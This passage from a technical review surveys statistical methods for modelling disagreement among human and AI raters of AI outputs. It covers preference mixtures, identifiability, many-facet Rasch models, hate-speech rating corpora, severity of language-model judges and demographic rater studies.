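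NUTMEG also needs more labels per item when a group is small. Five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on a minority's opinions when it made up 30% of the raters, but more than 15 were needed when it made up 10%. With random assignment and five labels per item, nearly 60% of items receive no label from a 10% minority, so the model must infer the minority's opinion from similar items. Ivey and colleagues recommend ensuring that each group labels enough items, since collecting more labels from everyone is an inefficient way to do this.

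NUTMEG's main limitation is that it requires each rater's group as an input. Demographic data can supply this, but a developer must know in advance which characteristics matter, and must collect and protect personal information. A rater who differs from their demographic group has the same problem Cem had in the Dawid–Skene model.

### Grouping raters by agreement

Another option is to infer the groups from the labels. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, measured how often each pair of raters agreed on the items they had both labeled, using Cohen's kappa for tasks with one label per item. They converted agreement into distance and grouped nearby raters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. They needed no personal information about the raters, only an anonymous ID for each. For example, the method sorted 11 people who had rated the sentiment of Nigerian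 Pidgin social media posts into clusters of three, three and five.

Belay and colleagues used 40 datasets of sentiment, emotion and hate speech in 18 languages. In 25 of them, the same few people had labeled every item, so each rater counted as a cluster. On 11 of the other 15, a set of classifiers each trained on one cluster beat a set each trained on one rater. The cluster-based set also beat a classifier trained on majority labels on 11 of the 15.

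These gains don't show that the raters in a cluster share an outlook. Belay and colleagues scored the classifiers against majority-vote labels, so a higher score means a better prediction of the consensus. Pooling labels also helps when some raters contribute little data. In the Pidgin dataset, one rater labeled 46% of the posts and another only 4%, and a classifier trained on the second rater alone would be weak whatever that rater's views. Random clusters of the same sizes would be a useful comparison, because they would also pool data but wouldn't group raters by outlook.

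K-means also returns as many clusters as the user asks for, even if raters differ only by degree and form no groups. Belay and colleagues set the number of clusters to the minimum number of labels per item, usually three, and preferred odd numbers to avoid ties. That is convenient for voting, but it is not evidence of how many kinds of rater there are.

### Mixtures of Bradley–Terry models

Preference data consists of comparisons, so the latent-class model for it is a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. Each hidden group has its own scores, and the overall chance that A beats B is the average of the groups' chances, weighted by group size. The population in the previous section, with 70% leaning toward A and 30% leaning strongly toward B, was such a mixture.

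EM can fit such a mixture too. One step calculates the probability that each rater belongs to each group, based on how well the group's scores predict that rater's choices. The other refits each group's scores, weighting each rater's choices by the probability that the rater belongs to that group. Suppose two groups are the same size, and on any prompt, members of the first pick the shorter answer 90% of the time and members of the second pick it 10% of the time. A rater who picks the shorter answer on one prompt has a 90% probability of belonging to the first group. If the rater picks it on two different prompts, the probability rises to about 99%.

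This calculation assumes that the groups' habits are already known. Learning the habits and the memberships together is harder, and with some kinds of data it is impossible.

Suppose 1,000 people each compare A with B once, and 500 choose each answer. They could all be indifferent, or they could form two opposed camps whose members pick their favorite 90% of the time. Half the choices go to A in both cases, so more people would not help. Asking the same people again would. An indifferent rater gives the same answer twice 50% of the time. A member of a camp does so with probability

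0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

With 100 raters, the standard error of the match rate is at most 5 percentage points, small enough to tell 50% from 82%.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) turns this into a general rule. Lasting disagreement is measured as the rate at which two different raters disagree minus the rate at which one rater contradicts their own earlier answer. (This equals half the variance, across raters, of their average choice when A counts as +1 and B as −1.) For the two camps it is 50% − 18% = 32 points, and for indifferent raters it is zero. InstructGPT's contractors disagreed with one another about 27% of the time. None of that disagreement would be lasting if they had contradicted themselves equally often, but most of it would be if they had done so only 10% of the time.

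The rule assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, apart from the rater's stable leaning. An indifferent rater will seem to have a firm preference if they remember their first answer and repeat it, or if they always pick the answer on the left and the order stays the same. Raters can also differ consistently for reasons other than taste, and Saravanan and colleagues say they do not treat all persistent disagreement as meaningful pluralism.

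A third possible explanation for an even split is that people have no preference but the form makes them choose, perhaps because they think the answers are tied or can't be compared. Repeating the question doesn't distinguish this from wavering, since both give a match rate of 50%, but a "no preference" button does. A lopsided result is just as ambiguous. If 70% choose A, the raters may be wavering or firmly split, or only 40% may prefer A while the other 60% have no preference and choose at random. A developer might average the answers if raters are wavering, personalize answers if they are firmly split, and ask users for more detail if most have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that no test on anonymous forced choices can reliably distinguish such cases, though they checked their results only on synthetic data.

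*Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, a 2026 position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, shows how a pooled model can look accurate while predicting each group poorly. The paper simulates two groups with opposed preferences over five attributes. A pooled Bradley–Terry model fitted to both learns weights near zero, as if nobody cared about any attribute. Its mean squared error is 0.008 on the combined choices (an error of roughly 9 percentage points in predicted probability) but 0.06–0.07 within each group (roughly 25 points). A developer who checks only the combined error would miss this. As the simulated groups move apart, the ratio of within-group error to combined error grows from 1.08 to 4.32. The paper recommends that researchers report the makeup of their groups, the estimates within each group,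 the size of the identification gap, and how much the results depend on prior assumptions about the mixture.

### When comparisons reveal the groups

In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) extend the example of the two camps from one pair to all pairs. They assume that a rater's score for an answer is a weighted sum of its features, such as relevance or style, and that the weights differ between people. If half the population has one set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite set, every possible pair splits 50/50. A developer who collects only one choice per person therefore cannot distinguish this population from an indifferent one.

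Offering raters a third answer can distinguish two opposed camps from indifferent raters. Suppose answers differ only in length. Half the raters prefer longer answers and half prefer shorter ones, and each rater picks the preferred answer 90% of the time when comparing short with medium or medium with long. Shown all three together, raters who prefer longer answers pick short 1% of the time, medium 10% and long 89%, and the other camp does the reverse. Overall, short and long each get 45% of the choices and medium gets 10%, whereas indifferent raters would choose each a third of the time. No single taste in this model could produce the 45/10/45 split, because a rater who prefers longer answers is always more likely to pick medium than short, and one who prefers shorter answers is always more likely to pick medium than long.

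Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem from econometrics that generalizes this point. If infinitely many raters each choose once among at least three options, the data determine the whole distribution of weights. The theorem requires that features vary enough across answers, that the answers a rater sees not depend on the rater's tastes, and that the distribution of weights not have extremely heavy tails. It also assumes that rewards are linear in known features, which is a big simplification of a modern reward model.

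Their experiment with limited data was less decisive. They simulated raters who each made one choice and had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites. When EM grouped the raters by their choices between two options, the resulting models predicted the two opposed personalities' preferences with 52% and 55% accuracy. With choices among three options, accuracy was 58% for both. Models trained on a large dataset with the true personalities labeled reached 76% and 77%, so adding a third option recovered only a modest part of the accuracy lost without those labels.

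Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), however, proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that anonymous pairwise comparisons almost always determine a mixture of two Bradley–Terry groups if everyone compares answers from the same set of at least five. Four answers are too few because they give only six win rates, while the model has seven unknowns: three score gaps for each group and the groups' relative size. Five answers give ten win rates for nine unknowns. Several solutions could still fit even with more win rates than unknowns, so the researchers needed algebraic geometry to rule that out.

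"Almost always" here means generic identifiability, which allows exceptions that make up a set of measure zero. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of the theory, distinguishes this from strict identifiability, where every possible mixture has a unique solution apart from the naming of the groups. Two exactly opposed camps of equal size are one of the exceptions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues have a fair reason to call these cases pathological, since real camps will rarely be exact opposites. But their theorem assumes perfectly known win rates. Camps that are nearly opposed produce win rates near 50%, and telling them apart from indifferent raters may take far more data than anyone will collect.

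The theorem also fits preference datasets poorly. A typical dataset has thousands of prompts, each with its own two answers, and no fixed set of five answers that every rater compares. Only the reward model's assumptions about which answers are alike can link the prompts.

Longer rankings contain more information, because one person supplies all of it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, study mixtures of Plackett–Luce models, which extend Bradley–Terry to rankings by treating them as a series of choices: the best answer first, then the best of the rest, and so on. Consider two equally large groups that rank four answers as

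A, B, C, D and B, A, D, C

and compare them with two groups that rank the same answers as

A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D

Rankings of any three of these answers look identical in both populations. They show that half the people prefer A to B and that half prefer C to D, but only rankings of all four answers show whether these are the same people.

Li, Wang and colleagues adapt an earlier result showing that, with k groups and rankings of m answers, some mixtures cannot be told apart whenever m is at most 2k − 1. Two groups therefore need rankings of at least four answers, and three groups need at least six. In a synthetic test with a small language model, grouping by pairwise comparisons was no better than random guessing for three or four groups, while grouping by longer rankings recovered the groups.

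Chidambaram and colleagues find that three options are enough, but they make a different assumption about scores. The limit on ranking length applies when every answer has its own unrelated score in every group, and one pair of mixtures that can't be told apart is enough to establish it. Chidambaram and colleagues assume that scores are linear in features that recur across many answers. If A and B differ in tone and C and D differ in length, other sets of three will include answers that differ in both, and these reveal which tastes in tone and length go together. Three options are enough only to the extent that this linear model is right.

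Because few raters want to rank six long answers, Li, Wang and colleagues propose lengthening the rankings by generating extra answers with an untuned model and placing them, unranked, below the ones that people ranked. They prove that this makes the groups identifiable if there are at least as many extra answers as groups and the extra answers all have different scores. In a check with trained ranking models, more than 81% of the extra answers scored below the existing ones. The full method improved the accuracy of grouping by an average of 43.7% over a single ranking model and a Bradley–Terry mixture. However, no rater saw the extra answers, so the added information comes from assuming that every group would rank them below the others. Also, in one of the main test datasets, the "groups" were evaluation criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness, which may be easier to separate than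 groups of people.

### What data a study must collect

The easiest improvement is to keep an anonymous ID for each rater and publish it with every rating. Comparisons from the same person carry information that separate ones lack. According to Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, one common method for recovering groups requires at least three comparisons from the same type of rater. Chidambaram and colleagues show that sufficiently varied pairs can even reveal the weight one person gives each feature, but the number of pairs must grow with the number of features, and realistic reward models have many.

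Rater IDs are of little use if raters never see the same items. In the NUTMEG simulation, 150 people each labeled about 17 of 500 items. Two raters had on average fewer than half an item in common, so a clustering method based on agreement would have almost no shared labels to compare. Having everyone rate the same block of items solves this problem. The block should include items on which the developer expects raters to disagree, because items with obvious answers mostly identify careless raters.

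A study also needs some repeated comparisons, spaced far enough apart that raters forget their first judgment, and with the order of the two answers reversed. Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting repeats on a smaller calibration set alongside ordinary comparisons. This is practical for estimating how much disagreement is lasting across the whole dataset, but classifying each pair separately takes far more judgments. Their guarantee for a single pair, with 95% confidence and a margin of 0.1 on their scale, requires about 15,000 repeated judgments and four times as many ordinary ones. The bound is conservative, but even a small fraction of that number would be too many to collect for each pair in a dataset of thousands.

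Repeating a question shows whether raters differ on it in a lasting way. To learn whether the raters who disagree on one question also disagree on the next, researchers need the same raters to judge many different pairs. Offering a third answer, or asking for a ranking of four or more, collects more information per session, and a "no preference" option keeps forced guesses out of the data. InstructGPT's contractors already ranked four to nine answers at a time, so some of this fits ordinary practice. If a particular small group matters to a study, researchers should recruit enough of its members to cover each item, and record membership with their consent.

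It should also hold back some of each rater's choices to test the groups. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that preferences most likely lie on a continuous spectrum, which discrete types only approximate, and that EM can reach different answers from different starting points. A two-group model is credible if it predicts the held-back choices better than a single reward function does, and if different starting points lead to the same groups. It should also predict better than a model in which raters differ only by degree, such as in strictness, because strict raters also agree with one another and can be mistaken for a separate group.

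## Item response models: separating strictness from what is being rated

Under the Dawid–Skene model in the previous section, Cem misses two harmful answers in three. His labels can also be explained without any errors. Ana flagged answers 1, 2, 3 and 6; Ben flagged 1, 2 and 3; and Cem flagged only 1. All three may rank the answers the same way by harmfulness and differ only in how harmful an answer must be before they flag it. One shared ranking and one cutoff per rater reproduce all 18 labels.

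Item response theory (IRT) uses statistical models to separate a rater's strictness from the quality of what is being rated. It comes from educational testing, where a low mark can mean a weak essay or a strict examiner.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The simplest IRT model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, concerns students answering test questions. The probability of a correct answer is the logistic function of the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a question in place of the second answer. When people grade the work, the result also depends on the grader, so in the late 1980s the psychometrician John Linacre added a term for the rater. His many-facet Rasch model predicts which of two neighboring categories, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", a rater will choose:

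log(P(higher category) / P(lower category)) = object score − item difficulty − rater severity − category threshold

The object is whatever people are rating, such as an essay or an AI answer. Researchers usually want to know its score. An item is one question on the rating form. On a difficult item, such as whether a comment calls for genocide, raters give high ratings only to extreme objects. The threshold is the extra step needed to move up from one rating category to the next.

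If a yes-or-no question has a difficulty and threshold of 0, and an object has a score of 1, the log-odds of "yes" are 1 minus the rater's severity. A rater with a severity of −1 has log-odds of 2 and says yes with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or 0.88. For the same object, a rater with a severity of +1 has log-odds of 0 and says yes with probability 0.50.

With more categories, the model adds up the steps leading to each one. Suppose the options are "disagree", "neutral" and "agree", with thresholds of −1 and +1. For the same object, a rater with a severity of 0 chooses them with probabilities of 6%, 47% and 47%, while a rater with a severity of 1 chooses them with probabilities of 21%, 58% and 21%.

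Researchers can estimate severity without first knowing the objects' scores. Suppose two raters answer the same yes-or-no question about the same object, and only one of them says yes. The odds that it was the first rater are

e^(score − severity₁) / e^(score − severity₂) = e^(severity₂ − severity₁)

When two raters disagree about an object, the odds of which one said yes depend on their severities and not on the object's score, which cancels out. If their severities are −1 and +1, the lenient rater will have said yes in about 7.4 disagreements for every one in which the strict rater did, whether the objects are mild or extreme. We can therefore estimate the gap in severity by counting the disagreements in each direction. This works only if the two raters rated some of the same objects, or are connected by a chain of other raters in which each rater shares objects with the next.

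The word "severity" can mislead outside education. A severe examiner gives fewer high marks, but on a hate speech form the high categories mean "more hateful", so a severe rater flags less content.

### What a single severity number leaves out

Severity shifts all of a rater's judgments in the same direction. If one object has a higher score than another, the model predicts that every rater is more likely to put the first in a higher category, so it cannot represent two people who rank the objects differently.

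Suppose a fourth rater, Dia, flags the swearing in answers 2 and 3 but not the weapon instructions in answer 1, because she thinks anyone could find them in a library. No cutoff on the shared ranking produces this pattern. When everyone labels the same answers, a Rasch model's estimate of severity depends only on how many answers a person flags. Dia flagged two, so the model places her between Ben, who flagged three, and Cem, who flagged one, and treats her as a moderately strict rater who shares their ranking. Her disagreement with that ranking shows up only in the residuals, the differences between her labels and the model's predictions.

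The estimates hide two opposed groups of raters more completely, as they do in a pooled Bradley–Terry model. If half the raters give high marks to long answers and the other half to short ones, the model gives long and short answers the same score and every rater the same severity. The only sign of the split is large residuals, which careless raters also produce.

The ordinary version of the model assumes that all raters are equally consistent (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, 2026). Generalized versions multiply the right side of the formula by a slope for each rater. For example, a rater with a slope of 2 says yes to an object with a score of 1 88% of the time and to an object with a score of −1 12% of the time. For a rater with a slope of 0.5, those figures are 62% and 38%. The rater with the lower slope is no stricter, but their ratings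 give less information about the objects. Mignemi and colleagues also let a rater be stricter on particular items or toward particular objects, let a rating depend on the object the rater saw just before, and let the slope change during a session as raters learn or tire.

An adjustment for each pair of rater and object could account for Dia's view of answer 1. But their model treats these adjustments as independent draws from a bell curve around zero, so it would not predict that she will also accept the next set of weapon instructions. Predicting that requires a term for a whole class of objects, such as "Dia rating weapon instructions". Psychometricians call it differential rater functioning when a rater's severity depends on the kind of object being rated. These terms can reverse the order of two objects for one rater but not another, which a single severity for each rater cannot do. However,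 researchers must specify the classes in advance.

Some psychometricians object on principle to letting slopes differ between items or raters. When slopes differ, the curves for two items or raters cross, so which one is stricter depends on the object being rated. Rasch's followers want a scale on which these comparisons are the same for every object, and they treat data that do not fit the model as a reason to revise the questions or examine the raters. This approach is sensible for building a measuring instrument but riskier for studying how tastes differ, because a rater with unusual tastes does not fit the model either.

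### The Measuring Hate Speech corpus

The largest application to online text began at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) replaced the usual question "Is this hate speech?" with a scale running from counterspeech and support, through neutral comments and insults, to violence and genocide. Raters answered ten items about each comment that mentioned an identity group, covering sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation, status, attack or defense, dehumanization, violence, genocide, and whether the comment was hate speech overall.

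*The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset of 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, rated by 11,143 workers in the United States on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each worker received 20 ordinary comments and 6 from a small shared reference set. Each ordinary comment was meant to get four ratings, while each reference comment got between 500 and 1,200. This overlap linked all the raters in a single network, so the model could compare their severities.

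The fitted items mostly fell in the expected order. Negative sentiment was the easiest to endorse, with a difficulty of −2.62, followed by insult at −0.94, dehumanization at 0.61, violence at 2.22 and genocide at 3.11. The reliability of the raters' estimated severities was 0.94, which means that about 94% of the variation in those estimates reflects differences between raters rather than estimation error. If the raters had differed only by chance, the reliability would have been near zero. This is strong evidence of lasting differences in strictness, though 0.94 may be too high because the model treats a rater's ten answers about one comment as independent, when a single strong impression can influence all ten.

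Kennedy and colleagues judge data quality by whether each rater applies their own standard consistently, whereas most annotation projects measure how often raters agree. They expect a lenient and a severe rater to disagree about borderline comments. When they trained a neural network to predict the ratings, they gave it each rater's severity as well as the comment's text, so that the network could separate the effect of a rater's leniency from the effect of the wording.

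They also fitted the model four times, removing more low-quality raters each time. Some filtering is unavoidable when workers are paid by the task. But they judged quality with the same kind of model, so a consistent rater with Dia's opinions could be removed along with people who clicked at random.

### Raters and comments about their own group

Most of the same team then tested whether a rater's severity depends on which group a comment targets. In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) fitted the model separately to comments aimed at Black people and comments aimed at white people, keeping the item difficulties fixed. This gave two severity estimates for each of the 4,276 raters who had judged both kinds.

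The median Black rater's severity was 0.35 lower for comments aimed at Black people, which multiplies the odds of choosing the more hateful category by 1.42. A rater who would otherwise choose it half the time would choose it 59% of the time. For white raters the multiplier was 0.97, which is almost no difference. Raters within each group varied widely, and the shift in severity also differed by political ideology, religion, gender and sexual orientation, but not by income or education. Agreement statistics would not have revealed this pattern, because Black raters agreed with one another about as much as white raters did.

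Sachdeva and colleagues also added a term to the model for each rater and target group. Most of these terms did not differ significantly from zero, but this is weak evidence that most individuals have no lean, because each rater had judged on average no more than about six of the relevant comments. A third version pooled the raters by race and covered eight racial groups. White, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters were all significantly more likely to see hateful features in comments aimed at their own group. Latinx raters were not, even though the corpus has plenty of their ratings. Most terms for raters judging comments about other groups were small and not significant.

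Race therefore affects these ratings but explains little of how people differ. In *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026) reanalyzed 44,813 ratings of comments aimed at people of color to test whether the wording that predicts a high hate score differs between white raters and raters of color. It does, but the difference explains only 1.9% of the variance remaining after accounting for the wording itself and the average difference between the two groups. White raters seemed to respond more to explicit words of attack, and raters of color more to context-dependent language. These descriptions are tentative because they changed when the researchers represented the words with a different language model, though the small overall effect was more stable.

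### Language models on the human scale

A language model can fill in the same form, so researchers can estimate its severity too. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, did this for nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B. To place the models on the corpus's human scale, they fixed the comment scores and item difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings, then estimated each model's severity from its answers about 70 reference comments.

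All nine models were less severe than the median human, so they flagged hateful features more readily. In a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe (r = 0.52), so they were closer to the typical human. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that more capable models may make finer distinctions, but also that training practices may have changed over time. A correlation across models released at different dates can't separate these explanations.

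They also built a scale from the models' ratings alone, using up to 5,990 comments. The order of the comments on this scale correlated at 0.916 with their order on the human scale. A rank correlation doesn't measure severity, so this figure alone can't show that the models could replace the human raters. A judge that placed every comment the same distance above its position on the human scale would still get a correlation of 1. The correlation also hid differences between items. The models applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than their overall severity predicted, and were generally more reluctant to say that a comment dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. Of the 90 model-by-item terms that measure these differences, 30 were statistically significant. The models seem to read the general label broadly and the extreme items literally.

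The models' severity also depended on which group a comment targeted. Sachdeva and Boudol tested nine models on 14 target groups, and 82 of the 126 model-group terms were significant. Even at a lenient 10% threshold, chance alone would produce about 13. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and most did so for comments about Jewish people. The models generally flagged comments about gay people less readily than expected. The more capable models were generally more severe than expected on comments about Black people, while the less capable ones were generally less severe.

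"Expected" here means relative to the human scores, which come from raters with their own leanings. The terms show that the models differ systematically from this pool of raters, but not whether the models or the raters are right. With thousands of comments, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

Some of the models' severity came from the order of the questions. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed it, putting genocide first and sentiment last, four of the nine models, all among the less capable, became significantly more severe. GPT-OSS 120B was the most affected, and its odds of choosing the higher category fell by nearly half. The comments had not changed, so this shift is hard to describe as a taste or even a standard.

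The models' agreement with one another was also a poor guide to whether they used the categories sensibly. On a working scale, "strongly agree" should require a more extreme comment than "agree", but the fitted thresholds for the violence item were out of order even though the models agreed closely on it.

### Severity and stability in other AI judges

In a preregistered study, *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English, at least three times each. On the 1,000-point scale of Brazil's national exam, the most lenient and most severe models differed by an average of 219 points on the same essays. Yet all the models' scores correlated about equally well with human scores, at 0.47 to 0.56. A school that chose its grader by correlation would see almost no difference between two models that would fail very different numbers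 of students.

Sunkavalli found that the standard deviation of severity was 8 to 15 times as large among the models as among trained human examiners. The zero point of the Portuguese scale is less certain, because its human scores came from websites that correct practice essays and did not record who gave which score. The 219-point spread does not depend on that zero point.

A developer cannot measure a model's severity once and then rely on the result. All five changes of model version that Sunkavalli tested shifted severity, by up to 133 points. If a school switched versions between two years, its students could seem to have become much worse at writing. Rescaling each model against essays with human scores reduced this false decline from 133 points to nearly zero, and 30 to 100 essays were enough for most of the benefit. The rescaling removed the overall offset but not the models' disagreements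 with humans about individual essays. Averaging repeated scores from one model made its scores more stable but did not remove those disagreements either.

Sunkavalli predicted that adjusting for severity would change which models agreed best with humans, and that new versions would change in severity while their agreement with humans stayed the same. Both of these predictions failed, which is a reason to trust the positive results more.

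Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, propose checking whether a judge is stable before comparing it with people. They use the graded response model, which gives the probability of a score of at least k:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (quality − threshold k)))

Choi and colleagues treat four versions of one judge's prompt as the raters: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. Each version gets its own slope and thresholds, but all share one estimate of each answer's quality. If the wording matters little, answers that receive the same score should be about equally similar in estimated quality under every version. Choi and colleagues require this similarity to vary by less than 10% across versions. They also require at least 70% of the variance in the quality estimates to reflect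 real differences between answers. They applied the method to seven judges of text and images, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

If a judge passes, Choi and colleagues compare how wide a range of quality the judge and the human raters perceive, and measure the distance between their two distributions of quality estimates. The distance measure has a serious gap because it compares whole distributions rather than estimates for individual answers. A judge that ranked the answers in the opposite order to humans could have the same distribution, and so a distance of zero. The measure can reveal a difference in how a judge spreads its scores, but a developer would need another test to find a difference in which answers it rates higher.

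In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted separate many-facet Rasch models to eight human raters and 17 small open-weight language models that had all rated 1,600 news summaries on four qualities. The quality estimates from the human raters and the language models correlated at 0.37. The correlation rose to 0.69 when the researchers kept only the human experts and the larger language models, so weak judges explain much of the disagreement.

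Cong and colleagues then used the average size of the residuals to measure how hard each summary was to rate after the item response models had accounted for severity. Difficulty for humans barely correlated with difficulty for language models (0.09 to 0.15, depending on the method). This is weak evidence that the two groups differ, because residuals are noisy and noise alone would also produce low correlations. The pattern across qualities is better evidence. Factual consistency with the source was hard to judge for language models in 75% of cases and for humans in 51%, while coherence was hard for language models in 35% and for humans in 57%. Noise would not produce gaps of more than 20 points in opposite directions, so the two groups differ in some way that severity does not capture.

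### Rescaling reward scores for each rater

The same correction can be applied to a reward model's output. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, short for "per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage", leaves the reward model as it is and adds two numbers for each rater:

predicted rating = slope × reward + offset

The offset reflects how high a person's ratings usually are, much like severity with the sign reversed. The slope reflects how far apart they place good and bad answers. If two answers have rewards of 1 and 2, a rater with a slope of 10 and an offset of 50 should rate them 60 and 70, while one with a slope of 3 and an offset of 80 should rate them 83 and 86.

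Most people supply too few ratings to estimate these numbers well, so PEBS pulls each person's estimates toward the population average. The weight on the person's own estimate is

variance between raters / (variance between raters + error variance of this rater's estimate)

Suppose raters' offsets have a variance of 150, and the estimate of one rater's offset has an error variance of 50. The weight is 150/(150 + 50), or 0.75. If the offset estimated from this rater's ratings is 20 points above average, PEBS uses 15 points above average.

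Raj tested PEBS on 1,394 people in PRISM, a dataset in which participants from 75 countries rated AI answers from 0 to 100. With one slope and offset for everyone, the typical error in predicting a held-out rating (the root mean squared error) was 25.52 points. PEBS reduced this by 8.58%, to 23.33. Fitting each person separately, without pulling the estimates toward the average, gave 23.73.

This improvement comes from learning how people use the scale. Both raters in the example above prefer the second answer, as would anyone with a positive slope, whatever their offset. For these raters, PEBS therefore cannot change which of two answers the model predicts they will prefer. Only one of the 1,394 raters had a negative slope, and it was barely below zero, so the model ordered 68.34% of pairs correctly both with and without PEBS. If the gain had come from recognizing that some people prefer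 shorter or more cautious answers, this share should have risen.

Most of the gain did not depend on the answers being rated. Adjusting only the offsets cut the error by 7.46%, and Raj found that this kind of gain persists when the reward scores are shuffled so that they carry no information. The gain comes from knowing whether someone usually gives marks around 50 or around 80. That helps predict ratings or combine scores from different people, but it doesn't help predict which of two answers the same person will choose, because the offset applies equally to both answers and cancels.

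The adjustment has to be fitted to each person, because personal characteristics predict little of it. Of six characteristics, including age, education and political orientation, only gender had a clear relationship with the fitted numbers, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets. PEBS needs at least five ratings per person to be useful, and with about three it did worse than the common scale. Even with all the data, predictions became less accurate for 28% of raters. PEBS pulls its estimates hardest toward the average for people with few ratings, so it could model a small group with an unusual way of rating poorly if its members also rate less often. On a second dataset of harm ratings, the error fell by 9.66%, but on MultiPref, where people chose from ordered categories, it fell by only 0.47%.

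Raj also used the corrected scores to relabel preference pairs and trained a new model on them. For one base model, accuracy on pairs rose by an average of 12.9 percentage points. This is consistent with the earlier result because relabeling changes the training data. The gain is more likely to come from cleaner labels than from learning individual tastes, since the people in the test were not in the training data.

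The slopes are harder to interpret than the offsets. A rater may have a small slope because they avoid the ends of the scale, or because they care about qualities that the pooled reward model doesn't measure, so its scores predict their ratings poorly. Raj attributes most of the variation in slopes on PRISM to differences in people's values rather than to noise in their ratings. A rater's slope can show that the shared reward fits them badly, but finding out what they prefer instead requires a model that lets raters weigh the qualities of an answer differently.

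## Surveys of raters: are there systematic subgroups?

Latent-class models infer groups from the ratings. In most surveys of raters, researchers instead ask people for their age, gender, ethnicity or country, then test whether those who share a characteristic also rate alike. The claim that they do comes mainly from pre-2025 studies of offensive or unsafe text. Later studies have examined preferences between chatbot answers, or have separated group differences from individual differences more carefully.

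### Ratings of safety and offensiveness

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the United States judge the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Most projects collect three to five ratings per item, too few to compare groups on the same conversation. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity. Each rater answered 16 questions per conversation about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a single "yes" counted as rating it unsafe. Discarding 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, left 104.

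A safety expert also labeled each conversation and disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of them. In most of these cases, the expert chose "unsafe" while the majority chose "safe".

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, used these ratings to test whether members of a group agree more with one another than with everyone else. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and a version of it for pairs of raters from different groups. Their index is a ratio:

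group association index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

An index above 1 means members agree more with one another than with outsiders. The researchers shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters many times and recalculated the index each time to see how large it could be by chance.

| Group | Raters | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Index |
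|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| Latine raters | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Neither age nor gender had a significant effect on its own, and Latine raters were the only ethnic group with an index significantly above 1. The clearest results came from groups defined by both ethnicity and gender, which were also the smallest. White men had the highest index, but there were only nine of them. They marked conversations safe nearly three times as often as unsafe, compared with about twice as often in the whole pool, so shared leniency could explain much of their agreement. Asian women agreed more with raters outside their group than with one another, so they did not share a common view of safety in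 this sample.

The analysis covers 20 groups with three statistics each, and 17 of these 60 results were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about six, because the test counts only the tail in which the observed value falls. Seventeen is well above six, but the statistics overlap, so these are not 17 separate discoveries. Only two results remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They were the index for White men and Latine women's agreement with everyone else. That agreement was higher than expected, whereas a separate perspective would make it lower.

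The same method gave firmer results on D3, a dataset in which 4,309 people from 21 countries rated the offensiveness of 4,554 social media posts. The index was 1.36 for Sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for North America and 1.22 for Western Europe, and all three remained significant after the correction. It was close to 1 for the Indian and Chinese cultural regions. But raters from the same region still disagreed a lot. Alpha within Sub-Saharan Africa was only 0.142, compared with 0.104 between its raters and everyone else.

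For the POPQUORN dataset, described in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) recruited 1,484 people through the research platform Prolific, in samples matched to the US population by sex, age and race. In one task, 262 of them rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. Compared with Asian raters, Black raters scored the same comment an estimated 0.18 points higher, White raters 0.10 lower and Hispanic raters 0.41 lower. People aged 60 to 64 scored it 0.31 higher than those aged 18 to 25. Men and women did not differ detectably.

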